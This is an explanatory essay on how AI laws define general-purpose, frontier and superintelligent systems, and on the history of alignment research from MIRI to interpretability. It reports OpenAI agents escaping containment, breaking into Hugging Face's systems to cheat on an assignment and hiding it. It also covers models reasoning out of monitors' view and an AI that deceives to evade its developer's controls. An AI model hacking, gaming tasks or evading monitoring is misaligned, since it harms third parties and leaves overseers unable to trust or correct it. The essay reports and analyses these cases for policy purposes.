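The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and they contain no test of intelligence. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many other products, as they do with LLMs. People could still dispute how many tasks make a wide range, so the European Commission set a numerical criterion.

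A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives two such thresholds. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, a model may also count as posing "systemic risk", and its developer has additional duties, such as assessing and reducing the dangers.

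The condition about outputs exists because computing power alone is a poor indicator of generality. A program that used 10²⁴ operations to master chess would exceed the first threshold, but it would not qualify because it generates only moves. Under the Act, a model below the second threshold can still fall into the systemic-risk class by meeting other criteria. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines on these rules are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

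According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's working paper proposed 10²² operations for the lower threshold, as a proxy for generality and capability, and the final guidelines raised it to 10²³. A small language model could therefore have been general-purpose under the draft and not under the final text a few months later. This seems similar to the case of the Austrian job-seeker score, except that the Commission was openly choosing how many developers to burden, and nobody had to pretend that the software itself had changed.

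California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. Developers of these models must be open about safety and report serious incidents, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue face heavier duties. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), legislators responded to the bill's opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropping independent audits, and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. These limits came out of bargaining over who would have to comply, not from estimates of when a model becomes dangerous.

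### How a training run crosses the line

Engineers usually estimate the operations in a training run as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer first runs the network forwards to make a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

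Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. That is just under the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵. At 18 trillion tokens, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁵ and the law presumes a systemic risk. The total reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Position |
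| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Below every line |
| 10 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | General-purpose in the EU |
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose in the EU |
| 100 billion | 18 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | Systemic risk in the EU |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Systemic risk in the EU, frontier model in California |

Every numerical limit separates some nearly identical cases, so it is a weak objection that users would probably struggle to tell the two 100-billion-parameter models apart. A major advantage of counting operations is that a developer can do it before training starts, with no need for a panel to decide whether the model will understand anything. A more serious problem arises when the number of operations stops reflecting what a model can do.

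### Where the count fails

Better methods get more ability out of each operation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count towards the arithmetic, so the estimate is 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 was one of the strongest models that anyone could download at the time, and it came in at a third of the EU's upper threshold. (An outsider who multiplied by all 671 billion parameters would get nearly 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put it well over.)

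Reinforcement learning, which comes after the model has learned to predict text, causes a different problem because the simple formula leaves it out. SB 53 counts later reinforcement learning towards the total. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, likewise counts substantial later modifications towards its own threshold of 10²⁶, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

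Suppose the developer of the 9 × 10²⁴ model has it write 2 trillion tokens of attempted solutions to coding problems and then trains it on all of them. Writing takes 2 operations per parameter per token and training takes 6, so this adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The total rises to 1.06 × 10²⁵, and the model crosses the threshold, possibly months after its first release. These operations should be counted, but the count treats them as equal to the earlier ones. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding came from this stage, so a relatively small addition to the count can accompany a large change in ability. The count also leaves out the computing power a model uses while answering, which affects how well it does on hard problems.

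Thresholds work least well for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose the trillion-parameter model in the table writes 2 trillion tokens, and a model with 10 billion parameters is trained on them. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations, a thousandth of what the large one needed. A strict regulator might add the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to write the text, but the total would still be less than half of 10²⁵. The small model will usually be weaker than its teacher overall, though it can come close on the subjects the text covers, and those might be the dangerous ones. Counting the teacher's training as well would put the small model over the threshold, but then any hobbyist who trained a tiny model on a chatbot's answers would be treated as responsible for a systemic risk.

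Officials can correct some of this by changing the threshold. The July FRONTIER Act would have let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise its thresholds by rule. Raising them helps if ordinary models grow so large that the law starts to cover harmless ones, but efficient training and distillation call for a lower threshold or a different measure. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, is more flexible. It also starts from 10²⁶ operations, but the Secretary of Energy could replace that definition if Congress approved, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket.

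Other drafts add tests of company size, which create new gaps. An earlier federal draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, calls this the "Ilya loophole", because a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train frontier models without being covered. The July FRONTIER Act closed the gap by applying basic transparency and reporting duties to any developer as soon as it crossed the compute threshold. Spending on AI development also helped determine which companies had heavier duties.

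Compute thresholds seem reasonable as a first filter. They pick out the few companies whose models are most likely to have new and dangerous abilities, and those companies know when they have crossed one. Thresholds work poorly as a permanent boundary, because a developer can match last year's frontier models while staying below them. A law that used compute to decide which companies to examine, and then relied on tests of the models themselves, would depend much less on setting the threshold at the right level.

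### Banning superintelligence by definition

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence, a disputed concept. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and seek international agreements to the same end. It has not become law.

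*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives two definitions of artificial superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one of them. The first covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

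The first definition covers systems that match human thinking across many domains, which is far below what most people mean by superintelligence and closer to AGI. It would therefore ban much of what OpenAI has been trying to build since its founding in 2015. Like OpenAI's Charter, the definition does not specify which humans or how many tasks count.

A case about current systems could depend heavily on those choices. A prosecutor could cite the recent mathematical proofs and GPT-5's high marks on the school-like abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, while the defence could cite the models' failures on Epoch AI's office tasks. Both would be describing the evidence accurately, so a jury would have to decide what "broad" means. The clause about easy modification makes the decision harder, because the court would also have to judge a system that does not yet exist.

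The second definition is clearer about what lawmakers fear, and it doesn't require comparing a system with human thinking. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so officials would have to infer this from its lesser abilities.

### The precursor traits

The bill therefore also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first is a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)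 describes three more: the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

The sponsors have more or less conceded that today's models have the first trait. They said in their press release that these models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Whether doubling counts as "greatly" is debatable, but as Reason observes, "automate" has no such qualifier.

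Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating. This is strong evidence that leading models already display at least two of the traits, hacking and deception. The sponsors had this kind of event in mind, since their announcement referred to it.

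The same words could cover much less capable systems. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and Samuel's checkers program modified its own functions by changing its scoring rule as it played. "Uplift" also needs a baseline, because a model that explains published chemistry might help a novice a great deal and a specialist not at all. A court would presumably read the list in light of the bill's purpose and exclude poker programs, but the text would give developers little help in determining beforehand whether the law covered a new agent.

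Reason objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The same objection would apply to existing laws against keeping explosives or nuclear material. But an inspector can identify explosives with a chemical test, and nobody has an equivalent test for a capacity to deceive. Since the bill's criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, a laboratory could commit a crime by misjudging what its model might do.

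The bill's pause on advanced development would end once the new department had its rules in place. But if today's leading models already have precursor traits, the separate ban on such systems would still forbid them afterward. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, so he evidently expects much AI to remain legal. The sponsors may be content to lose the current frontier models, in which case Reason's main finding describes the bill working as intended. They would do better to argue for that openly, because the bill's title suggests a ban on something in the future.

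California treats deception, one of these traits, quite differently. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, state laws in California and New York count a model's use of deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report. Regulators can learn from many such reports without anyone having to decide what deception implies about the model's intelligence. But reporting does less to prevent the first serious incident, which is what Sanders and Casar care about most.

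A ban would also reverse the incentive to declare AGI that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once gave it. Under the Ban Act, a company that announced a system as capable as people across most domains would be giving prosecutors evidence. Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" came in the same month as the bill. If the bill had already been law, a company lawyer would have advised him not to make the remark publicly. Companies might then describe their models more modestly, and their public claims would become an even worse guide to what the models can do.

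President Donald Trump has made "superintelligence" harder to use in legislation. Roll Call reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". By his definition, the country is already racing China to win superintelligence, while the Sanders and Casar bill would make possessing it a crime.

### The other federal proposals

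Hawley's bill also defines superintelligence, but much less depends on the definition. Two trackers summarise it differently. CongressDocket describes superhuman cognitive performance, whereas Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a system that matches human cognition in most domains, works on its own for long periods and might modify itself. Under a ban, the difference between matching and surpassing people would decide who was breaking the law, but in Hawley's bill it would mainly affect a research programme. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, a compute threshold would determine which developers had to submit models to the Department of Energy, and the department would help Congress work out whether such systems could reach superintelligence. The department could propose options including nationalisation.

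*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three newer proposals that dominate the debate in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally.

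The SAFE draft addresses the same concern as the first precursor trait, but it regulates how companies do research, so it does not need to classify the AI system. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs, and could require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

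This wording has gaps too. A bound on growth requires a measure of capability, and different measures give different results, as Epoch's benchmark index and office tasks did for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A company could be within the limit on one measure and over it on another. A bound on inputs is easier to check, but it amounts to another compute threshold, with the failures already described. OpenAI has proposed that CAISI measure recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to that proposal, arguing that the necessary definitions and measures do not yet exist.

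A narrower bill from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators start asking developers for their internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work the systems complete without human review. That share is much easier to measure than intelligence, although companies would have to agree on what counts as review, since a person who approves a thousand changes an hour cannot check them carefully.

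An agency can revise the definitions as models change, which Congress does slowly, but this arrangement takes time to set up. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE draft's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. During those 18 months, the Secretary would largely decide whether a system had become too dangerous.

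## Which kind of AI safety researchers chose to study

Researchers who want to make much more capable AI systems safe have to start before anyone has built them, so they must guess how those systems will work. In the 2010s, researchers disagreed about this in the small field of alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some looked for a mathematical theory of reasoning agents that would apply however the agents were built. Others studied the machine learning of the day, because something like it might reach human-level intelligence first.

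### A theory of agents

Most of the theorists worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It helped to run the Singularity Summit, where Hassabis hesitated over the term "AGI" in 2010. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, credits the institute with writing in depth about how to give machines the right values as early as 2001, when very few others paid attention to the problem. In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to technical research. Its main programme, agent foundations, seeks a complete and principled account of how a machine should reason and make decisions.

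One of the programme's research problems is logical uncertainty. Suppose someone asks a computer program how likely it is that the digit of π in position 10³⁰ is a 7. Nobody can calculate that digit, so the sensible answer is one in ten. Standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because it gives probability 1 to anything that follows from the axioms and 0 to anything that contradicts them, and the definition of π already settles every digit. A reasoner who followed the rules perfectly would therefore have to know all of mathematics in advance.

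The same difficulty comes up when a machine considers writing an improved version of itself. The new program's code determines how it will behave, but predicting that behavior could take more computing power than the machine has. The machine therefore needs sensible probabilities for facts that it could deduce in principle but not in practice.

MIRI's answer, published in 2016, was logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical claims. A claim pays 1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. The prices are acceptable if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the market kept pricing claims of the form "this digit of π is a 7" at 0.2, a trader could sell one for every digit, collecting 0.2 each time and paying out 1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 0.1 per claim. To prevent this,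 the price has to settle near 0.1, which is the probability a sensible person would have given. The procedure is far too slow for real systems, but MIRI wanted to understand what good reasoning would look like.

Yudkowsky had criticised neural networks in 2008, before this programme began. He accepted that they could work, but his main objection was that nobody could see inside them well enough to trust them with great power, whereas people might design a more mathematical system to be understandable from the start. He also thought powerful neural networks were a long way off. That was a common view when one of their most enthusiastic supporters could point to little more than success at reading simple handwritten digits. Yudkowsky later admitted that neural networks had advanced much further and sooner than he expected. His objection about seeing inside them has held up better, since researchers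 still can't fully explain how a large network works.

### One safe design or all of them

Critics say that MIRI bet against neural networks when it hired people trained in mathematics and philosophy. Yudkowsky and his defenders reply that MIRI never assumed future AI would run on logic. They say it was asking what people would want from a powerful AI, and what would stop them getting it, however the AI was built. Yudkowsky says his group used logic so that it could assume away other problems and work on one confusing problem at a time, such as how a system could trust a successor more capable than itself.

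Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found that supporters had been giving several different justifications for the programme, sometimes without noticing. The most modest is that the research will be useful for some safety problems. A stronger one, which MIRI calls deconfusion, is that people have no hope of aligning advanced AI until they understand concepts such as agency much better. Supporters compare trying to align AI without that understanding to aiming a rocket at the Moon without calculus.

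In two other versions of the argument, the research produces a precise theory. In the first, the theory can help people build at least one safe system that they understand well enough to predict its behavior satisfactorily. In the second, the theory can give people that level of understanding of every system, including neural networks whose workings nobody understands now. Rice and Manheim call the second version much more demanding.

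The defence that MIRI's work holds for any AI design is literally true only if the goal is deconfusion. If the goal is a theory that produces one safe design, the work helps only if developers build that design, and companies already succeeding with neural networks had little reason to switch. Deconfusion might help with any design, but outsiders can't easily tell whether researchers are becoming less confused in a way that would help an engineer. One fairly generous critic put MIRI's chance of success very low but still thought it reasonable for one team to try, in case the people betting on neural networks were wrong.

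### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano, who was working at OpenAI by early 2017, made the main argument for the other approach in November 2016. He called it prosaic AI alignment. Prosaic alignment assumes that people will build advanced AI with roughly today's machine-learning methods, without any deep new idea about how intelligence works. His argument runs as follows:

1. Prosaic AGI is possible. Christiano put the chance at more than 10 per cent, because learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against methods that required people to understand thinking.
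2. Nobody would know how to align it. Developers would probably train it by reinforcement learning, which can make a system good at getting a reward that a computer can easily calculate. They had no way to turn what people actually want into such a reward.
3. Caution alone would be risky. Everyone might agree to use only weakened systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and a few could overtake the rest.
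4. Waiting wouldn't help much. Building prosaic AGI would fill in many engineering details, but the proposals for aligning it hardly depended on those details, so researchers could start at once.

For the second step, he imagined an automated company trained to maximise profit. It might sell cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also manipulate governments and extort people. The shareholders would benefit only as long as they kept control of the computers and the reward.

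The fourth step is an estimate of how much it would help to know the right design in advance. If there are four equally likely designs, and each needs a completely different safety method, a researcher who picks one now has a one in four chance of being right. Knowing the answer in advance could therefore make the work at most four times as productive. In general, the gain is at most one divided by the probability of the likeliest design, so starting early on a guess is not a bad choice if the guess is reasonably likely to be right.

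Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work might matter ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later. Someone who gave early arrival only a 20 per cent chance would still have a good reason to concentrate on it, because about 71 per cent of the value of their work would lie in that scenario (0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8). Prosaic AGI was also more likely if AI arrived early, since there would be less time to invent something else.

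A researcher could accept this argument and work on neural networks while thinking they would probably fail to lead to intelligence. This makes it easy to misread the field's choice of subject as a forecast that they would succeed.

MIRI's researchers mostly answered that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem can't be solved, and that good evidence of impossibility would be valuable because it might persuade developers to slow down or try something else. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 AI Impacts interview, he gave at least a one in three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper in advance. MIRI thought his proposals merely hid the central difficulty, but he wasn't convinced there was one. He also wanted aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI was more willing to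 settle for a system with narrow abilities.

The second step of Christiano's argument has held up well. Companies now use automatically checked answers in reinforcement learning, and these answers are very close to the easily calculated reward he described. His critics at MIRI could fairly say that this supports their pessimism as much as it supports his choice of subject.

### How a funder weighed the two

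In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research in unusual depth. MIRI chose five recent results for the review, four of them about logical uncertainty. The reviewers included eight outside academics and four technical advisers, among them Christiano and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

The reviewers generally found the work difficult but unimpressive, with one clear exception. The organisation compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. The advisers strongly agreed that the theory was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (neural networks with many layers) produced transformative AI within 20 years.

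Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It disclosed both the larger sum and its reasons for refusing it, which is rare. One reason was clearly a belief about how future AI would work. Open Philanthropy also cited MIRI's limited progress and worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner was putting mainstream researchers off the subject. It didn't say how much each reason counted.

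MIRI (2016) announced that the grant would support both agent foundations and a newer machine-learning agenda it had adopted that May, so MIRI was hedging too. The funder hoped some staff might do better on the new agenda, though it suspected that MIRI had less of an advantage there.

In 2017 Dewey published his own reasoning. He gave MIRI's theory about a 25 per cent chance of being applicable to advanced AI, and he was about 75 per cent confident that another approach, which he called learning to reason from humans, was more promising. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, so it could do something terrible only through a series of steps that people endorsed. Borrowing an image from Christiano, Dewey thought developers wouldn't need to capture human values perfectly, because a system with even a vague idea of what people want would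 know they don't want it to kill them and would ask for guidance when unsure.

He doubted that MIRI's theory would apply because he could find no case in which researchers had used a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner to fix or design a real AI system. He also noted that few AI researchers supported the work. He took this seriously but did not consider it decisive, because most philosophers had also ignored what he believed was a significant advance by MIRI in the philosophy of decision-making.

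Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, answered that basic theory tends to help engineers choose the right tools, as probability theory did in machine learning. He compared early design mistakes to a 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes.

Dewey put the chance that MIRI's theory would be very helpful at around 10 per cent. His numbers don't multiply out to exactly that, and he put question marks after the 25 and the 75, so they are best read as rough judgements. But that was enough for him to want to fund some of the work, since hardly anyone else would. He thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

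The grants that followed fit his estimates less well than one might expect:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Main reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | Doubts about its own negative review, and MIRI's early work on the problem |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | A partnership, with a seat on OpenAI's board |
| July 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million | Technical research on risks from advanced AI |
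| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million | An expert's praise for logical induction |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million | Continued support, handled by a committee |
| April 2020 | MIRI | $7.7 million | The committee's combined judgement |

The OpenAI grant was worth $10 million a year, about five times MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) justifies the grant almost entirely by the chance to influence a leading laboratory, so its size doesn't show that the funder favoured machine learning over theory by that margin. The page also argues that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within 20 years, which is a judgement about who would build it and how soon. It discloses that Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised the funder, and shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.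 These ties are a reason for caution about the advice, although Christiano had been the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI.

The Montreal grant is a better example of money for safety research on neural networks, since the institute was Bengio's deep-learning laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) lists the grant as $2.4 million over four years, or $600,000 a year, less than half of what MIRI was getting by the end of 2017.

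*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains why the funder increased its support for MIRI that October. An outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very favourably, and the funder had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. The funder also had more grantees by then, so a large grant would look less like an endorsement. It remained sceptical of the research but now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

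Open Philanthropy (2019) then added $2.65 million over two years. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2020)*, the funder wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee had set the amount. MIRI received about $14.6 million in these four grants. Its 2020 grant was more than 15 times its first, although the funder had announced no change of mind about whether the theory would apply. The belief that deep learning would produce advanced AI first seems to have limited MIRI's funding in 2016, but it didn't prevent the later increases.

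### If today's models are the wrong kind

Most AI safety researchers now study LLMs. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks they are probably preparing for the wrong kind of AI. He expects superintelligence to come from a different design that learns more like the human brain. In 2025 he guessed that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance treat LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence.

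His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out nearly blank. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, yet the same design let people invent farming, science and rockets without any biological upgrade. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so there must be at least one very powerful learning method that researchers haven't discovered.

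Byrnes argues that LLMs get nearly all their power by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but keeps them from going far beyond what people already know. People don't learn only by copying. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn from created a new one, and Byrnes doubts that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

He draws some alarming conclusions from this:

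- Training a brain-like system to human level might take one gaming graphics card, and a thousandth of the computing power that went into LLMs in 2022.
- Once such a system did anything clearly impressive, developers might need no more than 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. That could take up to two years, or happen within a single training run.
- Tens of thousands of people and groups around the world might then be able to build one, so rules about large data centres would achieve little.

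If Byrnes is right about computing power, these systems would fall below the legal thresholds. The largest models of 2022 took very roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations. A thousandth of that is 10²¹ to 10²², below even the lower European threshold of 10²³. Byrnes also points out that campaigns against LLMs could help the researchers he fears most. People developing new designs often describe them as more controllable or robust than LLMs, and they can tell worried regulators that they dislike LLMs too.

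One critic replied that weaker versions of a new design would come first and that developers would combine them with LLMs, so the change would be spread over a longer time. The basic recipe for an LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from the idea to today's models took years of work. Evolution also improves things in small steps, which suggests that the brain's method consists of many parts that are useful separately. Byrnes thinks the early versions wouldn't impress anyone, because LLMs would already be able to do whatever those versions could. Another commenter partly supported him, arguing that engineers who copy a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until they add the last part, even though its inventors improved it gradually.

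Critics also objected to Byrnes's standard for AGI. His example was an AI that founds a company and builds it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, which almost no human could do. He said the example was only meant to illustrate how much room for improvement remained.

The evidence since then is mixed. Byrnes expected LLMs to remain research tools, like search engines and programming software. That looks wrong for mathematics, given the recent proofs, and it fits badly with METR's estimate that AI has greatly sped up Anthropic's research. Epoch AI's finding that the best models still reuse existing ideas on research tasks fits his view better. We can't tell from any of this whether a much more efficient design exists. The cortex is good evidence that one does, but weak evidence that people will find it soon or that the last steps will be quick.

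Byrnes's figure of 95 per cent is also a guess, and it describes how people work more than what they believe. He concedes that many of them, if asked directly, would say the methods might change. The critic who defended gradual progress said his own view didn't depend on LLMs reaching superintelligence. Christiano's 2016 argument explains how someone can reasonably spend a career on a design they give much less than even odds.

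### What would carry over

If Byrnes is right, tools for reading the inside of an LLM would probably need rebuilding, because they depend on how LLMs represent things. Tests of what a model can do would also be less reassuring. Byrnes expects the new systems to keep learning after release, so one could lack a dangerous skill when tested and acquire it the next week. Plans to have AI help with alignment research would also be in doubt, since he thinks any brain-like system good enough to help would find it easier to invent superintelligence than to help.

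Some of the work on rewards should carry over to brain-like AI. The brain seems to use something like reinforcement learning, so researchers would still face Christiano's 2016 question of how to turn human wishes into a training signal. He predicted that whatever AGI people built would probably share many techniques with prosaic systems. Careful procedures for testing a system in isolation should also carry over, and Byrnes wants researchers to work these out before anyone sees the new design as relevant.

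MIRI's programme might do better in this world than in the one Dewey expected. Dewey had little confidence in the theory, and most of what he had came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look like today's. But a theory of ideal reasoning might fit a messy, brain-like learner no better than it fits a neural network. Researchers would adapt most easily, because they could change subjects much faster than a method could be reworked. Dewey thought most of the value of his organisation's early grants would come from increasing the number of researchers who understood both machine learning and its risks.

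### Anthropic's change of plan

Safety researchers at the companies have been moving in the opposite direction from Byrnes, towards problems in the models they already have. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, is a recent example. For years its main aim was to understand models completely by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and working out how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

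One reason to study models' internals is that developers are losing an easy way to catch problems. They have relied heavily on reading a model's outputs and the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, researchers have to examine the models' internals. Two competing companies have reported this trend in their own products, though neither had an obvious commercial reason to disclose it.

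Another reason is that models have actually misbehaved. Lindsey cites attacks on real people's computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and interpretability is the natural tool for that. Lindsey's account is broadly accurate, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to conceal their cheating. This reason also suits the company, which has to explain such incidents to customers and governments.

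Lindsey acknowledges that the old aim was also proving difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists an earlier DeepMind report of negative results for sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for splitting a network's activity into interpretable pieces, and the team's decision to deprioritize them. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said he was influenced partly by Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. The disappointing results and the useful small projects would probably have pushed Anthropic in the same direction even without the recent incidents.

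None of these reasons requires believing that LLMs will become superintelligent. Someone who agreed with Byrnes could still want to know why a model attacked a stranger's computer. But the 6-to-18-month horizon makes more sense to people who expect danger from systems like today's, and it leaves less time for gaining understanding that might apply to other designs. The approach Lindsey finds most workable translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

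## Whether denying that a system is intelligent hides its risks

Researchers can investigate a model's misbehaviour without deciding whether the model is intelligent. In public debate, people often decide that first and use the answer to judge how much to fear the model.

The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives a careful version of this reasoning. It accepts that a generally intelligent system could be extremely risky and that nobody knows how to align one. But it cites LeCun, Marcus and the AAAI survey as reasons to think such systems are a long way off, and concludes that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems.

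### From "not intelligent" to "not dangerous"

The inference usually combines three claims:

- A system without real intelligence can't do much damage.
- A system without goals of its own does only what people tell it to do.
- Really intelligent systems are far off, so there is plenty of time to prepare.

Whether denying that a system is intelligent hides its risks depends on what the speaker thinks the system lacks. Someone who means, like Searle or Bender, that it doesn't understand anything has made no claim about what it can do. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, argues that chatbots will transform the world regardless of how they do their work.

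If people who deny that a system is intelligent mean that it lacks a particular ability, their claim is useful only for judging the dangers that require that ability. A system that loses track of its plans after a day is unlikely to overthrow a government in secret. It could still help a malicious person make a pathogen, because the person would make the plan and keep following it.

Saying that a system "isn't AGI" offers little reassurance about its risks, because it mainly means that the system lacks broad abilities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten humanity's survival without being human-level, general or superintelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise listed dangerous systems that could arrive before AGI.

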